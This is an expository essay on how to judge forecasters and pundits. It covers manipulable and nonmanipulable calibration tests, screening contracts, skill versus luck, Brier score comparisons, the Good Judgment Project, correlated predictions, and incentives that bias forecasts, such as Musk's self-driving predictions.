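Alice can require Bob to give a complete theory in advance, stating what he would forecast after every possible history, including those that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, say that any test an ignorant expert can't pass must use such predictions, which depend on data nobody has yet seen.

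Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. Alice, the tester, starts with a fixed list of weather sequences, such as all those with a finite number of wet days. For each one, she marks the other sequences that share its beginning, choosing beginnings long enough that the theory Bob submits gives all the marked sequences together a very small probability. She repeats this with that probability shrinking toward zero. Bob fails if the actual weather sequence isn't on the list but is marked every time. A forecaster who knows the true law passes with probability one, but however Bob randomizes among theories, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail.

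This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail. For any finite list of possible weather laws, Bob can make his chance of failing as small as he wants, whichever law on the list is true. The test also needs an endless sequence, although a modified version can reject a theory after a finite time if Alice accepts a small risk of failing a true expert.

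**Restricting the possible theories.** Suppose Alice knows that each day's weather is a toss of the same biased coin. She can ask Bob for the bias and pass him if his answer is within five percentage points of the frequency of heads over 1,000 tosses. A true expert will almost always pass. If Bob doesn't know the bias, then however he chooses his guess, there will be some bias for which he has only about one chance in ten of passing.

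The test gets harder to design if Alice must also pass an honest expert who is unsure of the bias, because Bob can then pretend to be unsure too. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) study this case, in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, and show that an ignorant expert can still pass any finite test that true experts are likely to pass. With endless data, there is a test that Bob can't be sure of passing, but there would be none if Alice allowed every possible law. By assuming that order doesn't matter, Alice risks rejecting a true expert on subjects where it does, which include most of those that pundits discuss.

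Foster and Vohra also describe a test that would be computationally hard to cheat. It treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors and fails any forecaster who doesn't give high probability to correct factors when they appear. To be sure of passing, an ignorant Bob would have to factor large numbers quickly, and much commercial encryption depends on nobody being able to do that.

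Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing how much probability two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) studies a similar test. In one example, rain depends on a fair coin, and one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain while the other always gives 10%. Both are wrong, but if it rains on five of ten days, the first forecaster gave that sequence about 135 times as much probability as the second.

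If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test either identifies that expert or shows that the other's forecasts were close to the truth. But whoever runs the test has to know that one of them is informed. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant forecasters, working separately, can both pass a test designed to find an informed one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that no test can always rank the true expert higher whatever the other forecaster does.

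Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test groups days by both experts' forecasts. On the days when Ann says 70% and Bob says 40%, the frequency of rain can't match both. A true expert passes with probability one, and an ignorant forecaster tested alongside a true expert can pass only under a set of weather laws that is small in a topological sense. But cross-calibration needs far more data than ordinary calibration. Two experts who use five numbers each create 25 groups, so fifty shared questions would leave an average of two in each group.

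Alice could also offer Bob a contract that makes him pay if he does badly, and see whether he accepts. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) propose comparing two experts' Brier scores, with the loser paying the difference to the winner and each receiving a small bonus. An expert who knows the true chance can expect at least the bonus, but an ignorant one has to worry that his rival knows it. If he thinks the chance of rain could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, his safest forecast is 50%, which could still be 30 points off. That would cost him 0.3² = 0.09 on average, so he will refuse the contract if the bonus is smaller than this.

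The contract deters ignorant experts even with a single question, but only if they judge it by its worst case. Overconfident ones will sign it. Two ignorant experts who always give the same forecast will also both collect the bonus.

With only one expert, whether Alice can screen out charlatans depends on how experts differ from them. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove that if experts differ only in what they already know, all charlatans will accept any contract that all experts accept. But a contract can screen out charlatans if experts know how to find out more. In their example, a trial has two possible outcomes, and two rival models each give a different outcome a 75% chance. Only an expert can run a pilot study, which points to the right model 75% of the time.

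Suppose Alice pays Bob $3.50 to name which of two outcomes he thinks is less likely, and charges him $8 if it happens. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes are equally likely expects to pay $4, so he refuses. An expert who runs a study that leaves him wrong only three times in eight expects to pay $3, so he makes 50 cents minus the cost of the study. A charlatan who thinks one outcome has less than about a 44% chance will accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every charlatan.

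Alice may not need to catch every charlatan. Olszewski and Pęski (2011) point out in *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts* that a decision maker may value forecasts that lead to better decisions, whoever makes them. Silva gives the example of the oracle at Delphi, whose priests may have given good advice because influential visitors kept them well informed.

### An informed expert who shades the forecast

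An expert who knows the truth can also hide some of it and still be calibrated. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever a client buys an asset, and the client buys if the analyst puts the chance of a gain at 50% or more. On half the days the analyst knows that the chance is 70%, and on the other half that it is 30%. An honest analyst would make a sale on half the days. But an analyst who says 50% every day is also perfectly calibrated, and makes a sale every day.

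Jain and Perchet (2026) show in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that, in the long run, an expert can stay calibrated while giving the same forecast on days with different true chances, as long as that forecast equals the average of those chances. Honest forecasts are therefore the most informative calibrated forecasts.

Their main example is a financial platform that wants its forecasts to look precise but also wants users to spend time on the site, which they do more when forecasts are vague. The true chance that the market will be in a good state is either 5% or 95%. With suitable weights on the two aims, the platform does best by saying 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it says 15% eight times in nine and 85% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the chance is 95%. The market is in a good state on (8 × 5% + 1 × 95%) / 9 = 15% of the days when the platform says 15%, so the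 platform passes a calibration test.

The Brier score does show the difference, averaging 0.0475 for the honest forecasts and 0.1275 for the shaded ones. But a user who sees only the second score can't tell whether the platform is hiding something or the market is hard to predict. Comparing it with the score of a rival who forecasts the same market honestly would reveal the shading.

### A pundit with fifty predictions

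Foster and Vohra's result describes what happens in the long run, and it matters little over fifty predictions. After fifty forecasts, Hart's method guarantees only that the expected gap will be at most about 26 points. Luck alone also produces large gaps. If someone knew the true probabilities and said 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% ten times each, their forecasts would differ from the observed frequencies by about ten points on average.

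Pundits have easier ways to look calibrated, because they choose their own questions. For example, they can toss a coin for each event to decide whether to ask "Will it happen?" or "Will it fail to happen?", and then always give yes a 50% chance. The answer will be yes about half the time, regardless of which events happen.

A pundit with a bad record can also repair it. Suppose only six of ten predictions made at 90% came true. If the pundit then gives 90% to thirty nearly certain events and all of them happen, the record becomes 36 out of 40, or 90%. The average Brier score also improves, from 0.33 to 0.09, because the new questions were easy. Unlike Foster's rule, this requires some knowledge, but only of which events are nearly certain.

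Foster and Hart suggest checking whether forecasters' current errors balance their past ones. They argue that calibration is so easy to achieve that we shouldn't be surprised to find it often among good forecasters, including superforecasters, and they don't accuse anyone of balancing errors deliberately. With fifty predictions, a reader can at least put them in date order and see whether a run of easy questions follows a run of bad misses.

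Failing a calibration test badly is more informative than passing one. Tetlock's overconfident experts failed a test that they could have passed without knowing anything about politics. A pundit who passes is better judged by comparing their forecasts with other people's, or with the base rate, on questions the pundit didn't choose. A reader can also use an idea from the nonmanipulable test and ask for forecasts that depend on events still to come, such as the chance of a recession if interest rates rise and the chance if they don't. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, but the pundit has to commit to both before knowing which.

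## Telling skill from luck

A pundit can build a good record by luck even when other people choose the questions. The probability that a good record came from luck depends on how hard it would be to achieve by guessing and on how rare skill is among pundits.

Suppose 1 pundit in 100 is skilled and gets 70% of yes-or-no calls right, while the other 99 guess and get half of them right. A viewer comes across a pundit who got at least 8 of the last 10 calls right. A skilled pundit does this well about 38% of the time and a guesser about 5.5% of the time, so a skilled pundit is about 7 times as likely to have such a record. But among 1,000 pundits, about 4 of the 10 skilled ones will have such a record, and so will about 54 of the 990 guessers. The chance that the viewer has found a skilled pundit is therefore about 4 in 58, or 7%.

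A longer record makes it much easier to tell skill from luck. Each correct call multiplies the odds that the pundit is skilled by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, a pundit with 42 right out of 60 has a 58% chance of being skilled, and one with 70 out of 100 has a 97% chance, though both have a lower hit rate than the pundit with 8 out of 10.

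Judging a short record requires some idea of how common forecasting skill is, because that assumption matters as much as the record itself. If 1 pundit in 10 were skilled, the chance that the viewer had found a skilled one would be 44% instead of 7%.

### How many questions it takes to compare two forecasters

Probability forecasts carry more information than yes-or-no calls, but showing that one forecaster is better than another still takes many of them. MacKay gives a simple way to work out how many.

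Suppose two forecasters give probabilities q and r to the same event, and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores is:

(q − X)² − (r − X)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2X)

Only X depends on luck. If the event's true chance is p, the variance of X is p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference between the two scores is 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². This is at most (q − r)², since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. Over N independent questions, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two people's forecasts.

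Now suppose one forecaster always states the true chance and the other is always off by δ. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by δ², as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. This gap equals two standard deviations when δ² = 2δ/√N, which gives N = 4/δ².

| Size of the weaker forecaster's errors | Expected lead of a perfect rival | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
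| 10 percentage points | 0.01 | 400 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 100 |
| 30 percentage points | 0.09 | 45 |

With errors of 10 points, the weaker forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. These figures apply to events with a true chance near 50%. Luck matters less for events that are nearly certain or very unlikely. If every event had a 10% chance, 4p(1 − p) would be 0.36, so 144 questions would be enough to reach the 2% figure instead of 400.

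In other ways, 400 is too low. With 400 questions, the expected lead equals two standard deviations, so the actual lead will fall short of that about half the time. To have an 80% chance of seeing such a lead, a tester needs about 800 questions. In practice, both forecasters also make errors. If one is typically off by 10 points and the other by 15, and their errors are unrelated, the expected lead is 0.0125 and the calculation behind 4/δ² gives more than 800 questions.

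Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, estimate that over 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error is 5 points smaller than a rival's will get the better score about 75% of the time, and one whose error is 10 points smaller will do so about 92% of the time. They point out that nobody needs to know the true probabilities to compare two forecasters, because the part of the score that comes from the events' own uncertainty is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels out. The comparison shows who is closer to the true probabilities, but not how close either of them is.

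MacKay applied this reasoning to his own success. In 2010 he won his department's World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches, beating a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds by an average of 0.002. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is above 0.02. His margin was a tenth of that, and he concluded he had probably been lucky.

### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

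Comparing the winner of a large tournament with everyone else is harder than comparing two people, because the winner is the person with the best combination of skill and luck. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities of the events ranged from 5% to 95%. The best contestant made no errors, the worst was off by 30 percentage points on every question, and the others were spread evenly between them. Errors were too high or too low at random.

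Contestants ranked around 100th for accuracy won most often, and the top-ranked contestants never won. Yet in the same model, a perfect forecaster beats someone with 10-point errors 87% of the time in a one-on-one contest.

A less accurate forecaster can win a tournament by luck. If a tournament has 100 questions and every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25 per question, for a total of exactly 25 (lower is better). Someone who says 40% or 60% at random can expect a total of 26, but luck will typically move that by about 1 in either direction, which gives them around a 15% chance of beating 25. Someone who says 30% or 70% can expect 29, give or take about 2. With a hundred or more such people in the tournament, a few will happen to have erred in the right direction on most questions. Aldous expects the winning total to be about 23, which the perfect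 forecaster cannot reach. The most accurate contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so having many of them adds little to the chance that one of them wins.

The effect is weaker when nobody is close to the truth. When Aldous gave the best contestant errors of 15 points and the worst errors of 45, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though less accurate ones still won surprisingly often.

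Aldous acknowledges that the model has an important weakness because it assumes contestants make unrelated errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them will happen to make a lucky combination of errors. When Aldous had every contestant overestimate the probabilities, the most accurate one had a comparatively good chance of winning. The winner of a real tournament is therefore unlikely to be the 100th best forecaster. But coming first out of 300 is weaker evidence of skill than most people would think, and prizes for first place weaken it further because they reward exaggerated forecasts.

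Aldous's result is also relevant to choosing superforecasters by their rank in a single season. Testing those people on new questions is the way to check whether they were lucky.

### The person who predicted the crash

People often decide which expert to trust by asking who predicted the last disaster. This can pick out a bad forecaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5 years in every 100 bring an economic crisis, and a warning sign appears before 4 of the 5 crises but also in 19 of the 95 ordinary years. A forecaster who predicted a crisis whenever the sign appeared would catch 4 of the 5 crises, but only 4 of the 23 predictions, or about 17%, would be right.

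Whenever the sign appears, a careful forecaster says 17% and a bold one says 90%. Both say 1% in all other years. Here is how they do over 100 years, compared with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

| Forecaster | Crises given a 90% chance | False alarms at 90% | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4 of 5 | 19 | 0.164 |
| Careful | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Always 5% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.048 |

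The bold forecaster can truthfully claim to have predicted four of the five crises, but has a much worse score than someone who ignores the warning sign. The careful forecaster has the best score, but never made a crisis forecast striking enough for a journalist to notice.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model to argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They found data consistent with this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. Their explanation, as summarised in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so are more likely to get one right.

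Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists in the survey who correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. The pattern went beyond Sohn, as the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst record overall, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

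A critic on the investment site Daily Speculations objected that the survey data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the study used an unfamiliar measure of accuracy. This is reasonable, because three years contain few extreme events, and one analyst's terrible record could be a coincidence. But the study doesn't rest on the survey alone, and the mechanism is hard to avoid. Anyone who overestimates the chance of crises will predict more of them than a careful person does, including more of the ones that happen.

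The finding applies to people known only for the prediction that came true, not to everyone who predicts a disaster. Someone who gave a crisis a 30% chance when others gave it 2%, and whose other forecasts also scored well, deserves credit.

### Cowles's test of stock forecasters

The best record in a group may be luck, and a natural test is to compare it with the best record that a group of guessers would produce. Alfred Cowles did this in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1932), which analysed 45 professional agencies that tried to pick shares or predict the movements of the whole market. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* quotes the results.

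| Group | Period | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services, about 7,500 share recommendations | January 1928 to July 1932 | 1.43% a year worse than the average share |
| 20 fire insurance companies | 1928 to 1931 | 1.20% a year worse than the average share |
| 24 financial publications predicting the market | January 1928 to June 1932 | 4% a year worse than random forecasts |

Cowles found that the most successful publications did little better, if at all, than luck would explain. He also found some evidence that the least successful did worse than bad luck would explain.

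Cowles also examined William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the Wall Street Journal, who made 90 forecasts of changes in the market over 26 years and got half of them right. An investor who followed his advice from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% from holding the shares in the Dow Jones index.

Hamilton's even split is only weak evidence that he had no skill. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 55% will get 45 or fewer right out of 90 about one time in five. The comparison of returns is also flawed. Dimand and Veloce note in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* that later researchers criticised Cowles for not adjusting for risk. An investor who sometimes stays out of the market earns less in good years but also risks less.

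Four and a half years is a short period, so Cowles returned to the question in *Stock Market Forecasting* (1944). By then more than half of the 24 publications had closed. He looked at 11 services with records of 10 to 15½ years and still found no evidence that they could predict the market. However, according to Dimand and Veloce, Cowles accepted that one unnamed forecaster had succeeded for too long for chance to explain. How impressive this is depends on how strict the test was and how many records Cowles checked. If 11 guessers each take a test that a guesser passes one time in twenty, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them will pass.

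Share prices are especially hard to predict because they already reflect what other investors know. Cowles's results therefore don't show that nobody can forecast elections, wars or economic growth.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran for the IARPA tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes its first two years, when participants received 199 questions. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. The average question stayed open for 109 days, and participants could change their forecasts until it closed.

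In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer a type of training and a way of working. Some learned to reason with probabilities, for example by looking for comparable past cases, some learned to imagine scenarios, and some had no training. Some worked alone, some could see the crowd's forecasts, and some worked in teams of about 15. Probability training and teamwork helped most, so the researchers kept only those two, with untrained and solo groups for comparison. They also moved the top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams.

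To measure skill, the researchers looked at 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Their average Brier score was 0.15 on the scale used earlier, compared with about 0.27 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. Since participants chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. They then checked whether the same people kept doing well, using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people score across questions. It was 0.88, and would have been near 0 if scores depended only on luck.

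The researchers also ranked everyone after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered 15 of them on average. They then followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the remaining questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for two years, by about half a standard deviation on average.

The top 2% of forecasters in the first year, called superforecasters, "actually got better" in the second, Tetlock and Gardner wrote in *Who is good?*. If luck had decided the first-year ranking, they would have been ordinary forecasters in the second year, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Superforecaster teams beat the average of the whole crowd by 65% and two prediction markets by 20% to 35%. According to the abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two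 years in a row. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the rankings were pure luck.

This is strong evidence against pure luck, but some of the superforecasters' second-year improvement probably came from teamwork rather than individual skill. They had joined teams of other excellent forecasters, and the experiment had already shown that teamwork improves accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of these elite teams were also more likely than others to share news and ask each other questions.

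### Which measures predict later accuracy

People who worked alone provide a cleaner test. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) studied 515 solo forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and tested which measurements from one half predicted accuracy in the other. They also looked at test scores and questionnaire answers. In this table, 1 means a measurement predicts accuracy perfectly, 0 means it doesn't predict accuracy at all, and a negative number means that people who scored higher forecast less accurately.

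| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox and not a hedgehog | 0.08 |
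| Rating oneself as an expert on the question | 0.00 |
| Having an advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Describing oneself as conscientious | −0.13 |

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else. Discrimination predicts it better than calibration does, which fits the fact that a forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing much. Closeness to the crowd's forecast also predicts accuracy well, because the crowd is usually more accurate than its members, and it can be measured before the outcomes are known. But it can miss the people who are right when the crowd is wrong.

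The result for foxes is surprising, because foxes did much better than hedgehogs among Tetlock's experts. The correlation of 0.08 is small enough to be chance. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that the questionnaire may have stopped working once people learned that "fox" was the flattering answer. They think it could still be useful for experts, as opposed to volunteers in an open tournament. How people behaved while forecasting, such as how often they revised their forecasts, was a better guide than how they described themselves.

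A correlation of 0.74 from a few dozen questions is compatible with MacKay's estimate that it takes hundreds to tell two forecasters apart. The volunteers varied greatly in skill and effort, so a few dozen questions are enough to separate diligent people from careless ones. Ranking the best forecasters against each other is much harder, because their errors differ by only a few points.

The 0.74 also partly reflects when people made the forecasts. Someone who habitually bets that nothing will change will do well on both halves of the questions if little changes that year. The correlation between people's ranks in one season and the next was only 0.37 to 0.44. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average in one season should expect to finish about 0.8 standard deviations above average in the next. That person is probably better than most people, but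 not as good as one season suggests.

Continued success is much weaker evidence of skill in some fields than in forecasting tournaments. Denrell points out that a firm that has a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage, so one year's luck can help it succeed in later years. Forecasters in a tournament gain much less from past luck, since good scores last year give them no head start on new questions.

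A forecaster's writing may also give some information about skill. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied people's written reasons for their forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Accurate forecasters wrote longer explanations, expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. Inaccurate ones used more emotional language. A program that saw only the text could tell the best 500 forecasters from the worst 500 about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is hard to interpret because most of these people had explained only about ten forecasts, so some of the top 500 had probably just been lucky. A 30% error rate is also too high for judging any particular person.

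### Predictions that succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a property analyst predicts that house prices will fall next year in each of twenty cities, and prices fall in sixteen of them. If the cities were independent and each prediction had an even chance of being right, a guesser would get sixteen or more right only about 0.6% of the time. But one rise in interest rates could push prices down in all twenty cities, so the analyst's record may be closer to one correct prediction than to sixteen.

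The effective sample size is the number of independent predictions that would carry as much evidence as a set of related ones. If every pair of predictions has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n results is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if they were independent. The effective sample size is therefore:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The analyst's twenty predictions, with a correlation of 0.5, carry about as much evidence as two independent ones. The exact figure is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

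| Predictions | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 80.2 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

Adding more cities barely helps. The effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many predictions the analyst makes, and that limit is 2 when the correlation is 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be almost impossible to notice, reduces the effective sample size of 400 questions to about 80.

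Correlation between predictions makes a guesser more likely to look brilliant. In a simple model where all twenty predictions share the same unknown chance of success and have a correlation of 0.5, someone with no skill gets at least sixteen right about 32% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the predictions were independent. They are just as likely to get at least sixteen wrong, but people rarely advertise bad records.

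Correlations are usually strongest within a subject and a period, so a grader can group predictions that depend on the same event or trend. Twenty predictions in four unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, have an effective sample size of about 6.7, more than three times as large as when they all depend on interest rates. Correlation is an especially severe problem for forecasts about AI, because so many of them depend on how fast the same few models improve.

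## Forecasters who gain from what they predict

Even a long record of independent predictions can mislead if the forecaster was not trying to be accurate. Forecasters can gain from predictions they don't believe. A company makes money when customers and investors trust its forecasts, a commentator gets attention, and a contestant wins a prize for finishing first. Some people can also use a forecast to bring about an outcome they want or prevent one they fear. These incentives bias forecasts in different directions, so a reader who knows what a forecaster stands to gain can often guess which way to correct.

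### Money from sales and investment

People who sell things usually gain from optimism, and stock analysts at banks and brokers are the best-documented example. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013), a review of research on strategic forecasting, describes several reasons for analysts' optimism. Optimistic forecasts bring in investment-banking business and trading commissions, and companies are more willing to talk to analysts who praise them. The review also cites Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik's finding that optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy.

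An unbiased forecaster's predictions are too high about as often as they are too low, but a forecaster who gains from optimism will mostly err on the optimistic side. A grader should therefore record the direction of each miss as well as its size.

Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars were all too optimistic. He runs the carmaker Tesla, which has sold a package called Full Self-Driving Capability since October 2016 and whose share price depends heavily on what investors expect of the technology.

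| When Musk said it | What he predicted | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service |
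| January 2022 | Self-driving safer than a human that year, and he would be "shocked" otherwise | The system still needed a driver to supervise it |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi rides for about half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla offered rides in Austin and, with a driver at the wheel, around San Francisco |

Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Promises are cheap* that Musk had by then moved his predicted date for a million robotaxis to 2026.

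These five predictions are the best known of many, so they can't give a hit rate. But Tesla missed every date before 2025 that Musk gave for full self-driving, so none of those dates was too cautious, and his next one will probably be too early as well. He may still have believed what he said. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in service by 2021, and it missed too. But Ford also gained from optimism, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the error came from financial interest and how much from the difficulty of the problem.

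Shareholders who lose money on a forecast like these can rarely recover it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives American companies two main defences when shareholders sue over a forward-looking statement. A company can show that it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It can also win if the shareholders don't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. An executive who makes a forecast aloud can refer listeners to a document for the warnings. Congress wanted companies to publish forecasts without fearing a lawsuit after every miss. The protection applies only to private suits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, can still act.

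In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a shareholder suit that accused Tesla and Musk of exaggerating the company's self-driving technology. The judge found that some of the statements concerned future plans.

Companies have less protection for statements about the present. In October 2016 Tesla said every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the package. That August another federal judge allowed Californian buyers to sue together over Tesla's self-driving claims.

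An executive can therefore miss the same target every year without breaking the law, as long as the executive believes each new date or the company attaches the right warnings. The lack of a penalty isn't evidence of good judgment. The warnings can be useful because they list what could make the forecast fail, in the company's own words.

### Attention and reputation

People who seek attention gain from forecasts that stand out, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tried to explain why many professional economists regularly stray from the consensus, the average of their forecasts, even though it is more accurate than nearly all of them.

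In their model, every economist has the same information, and those who turn out to be right share the publicity. Suppose the publicity is worth $100,000, and twenty economists agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If all twenty say 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting $5,000, or $2,500 on average. An economist who says 3% instead has only a 25% chance of being right but would keep the whole $100,000, or $25,000 on average. Others will switch too, until ten say 2%, five say 1% and five say 3%, when every forecast is worth $5,000 on average. A newspaper reader would then see wide disagreement even though all twenty economists believe the same thing. The average forecast would still be 2%.

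Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for planning, to stay close to the consensus, and independent forecasters, who need publicity, to stray from it. On average, the independents' forecasts were 0.82 percentage points from the consensus, compared with 0.37 for the industrial companies'. The independents also made the largest errors. But the type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the consensus.

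*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) argues that the desire to look well informed can instead pull forecasts toward the common view. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth, but one economist's private research points to 4%. If the research deserves as much weight as the common view, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume the economist is honest will infer from that forecast that the research pointed to 4%. But the economist expects growth of 3%, so the research would probably look more accurate if clients thought it had pointed to 3%. The economist can make them think so by announcing 2.5%.

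Clients who understand this will stop taking the number at face value. In the model, the economist can then convey only whether the research result was above or below the common view, not by how much. The economist's wish to look like a good forecaster makes the forecasts less informative.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated which effect was stronger, using 1,318 growth forecasts that economists gave to the magazine BusinessWeek between 1972 and 2004. The most accurate forecasts would have given the economists' private information a weight of about 0.13 and the common view 0.87. The economists gave their private information about 0.27, which suggests that they exaggerated to stand out. But the review acknowledges that the figures would be the same if the economists honestly overrated their own research.

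A laboratory experiment can rule out overconfidence, because the experimenters control what each forecaster knows. Newswise describes one by Debrah Meloso, Salvatore Nunnari and Marco Ottaviani. A forecaster saw the colour of a ball's shell and reported it to an evaluator, who then saw the colour of the core. In half the cases the shell matched the core, and in the other half its colour was random. The forecaster earned more when the evaluator thought the shell was more likely to have been informative.

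When eight cores in ten were blue, a forecaster who saw an orange shell could work out that the core was still more likely to be blue, by 4 to 3. Saying "blue" would therefore match the core more often than truthfully saying "orange", and the rate of misreporting was 63%. When only six cores in ten were blue, a core in an orange shell was twice as likely to be orange as blue. The forecaster then had much less reason to lie, but the rate was still 51%.

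### Whether audiences reward confidence

Forecasters have less reason to exaggerate if their audience punishes it. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either right every time or off by about 20 to 40 pounds every time, and participants learned the true weight for each photograph.

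With this feedback, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In a second study, where feedback was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the records of more confident advisers, although those were the records they most needed to check.

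Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found a similar reversal with witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, people at first found the confident witness more credible than the hesitant one, but found the hesitant one more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

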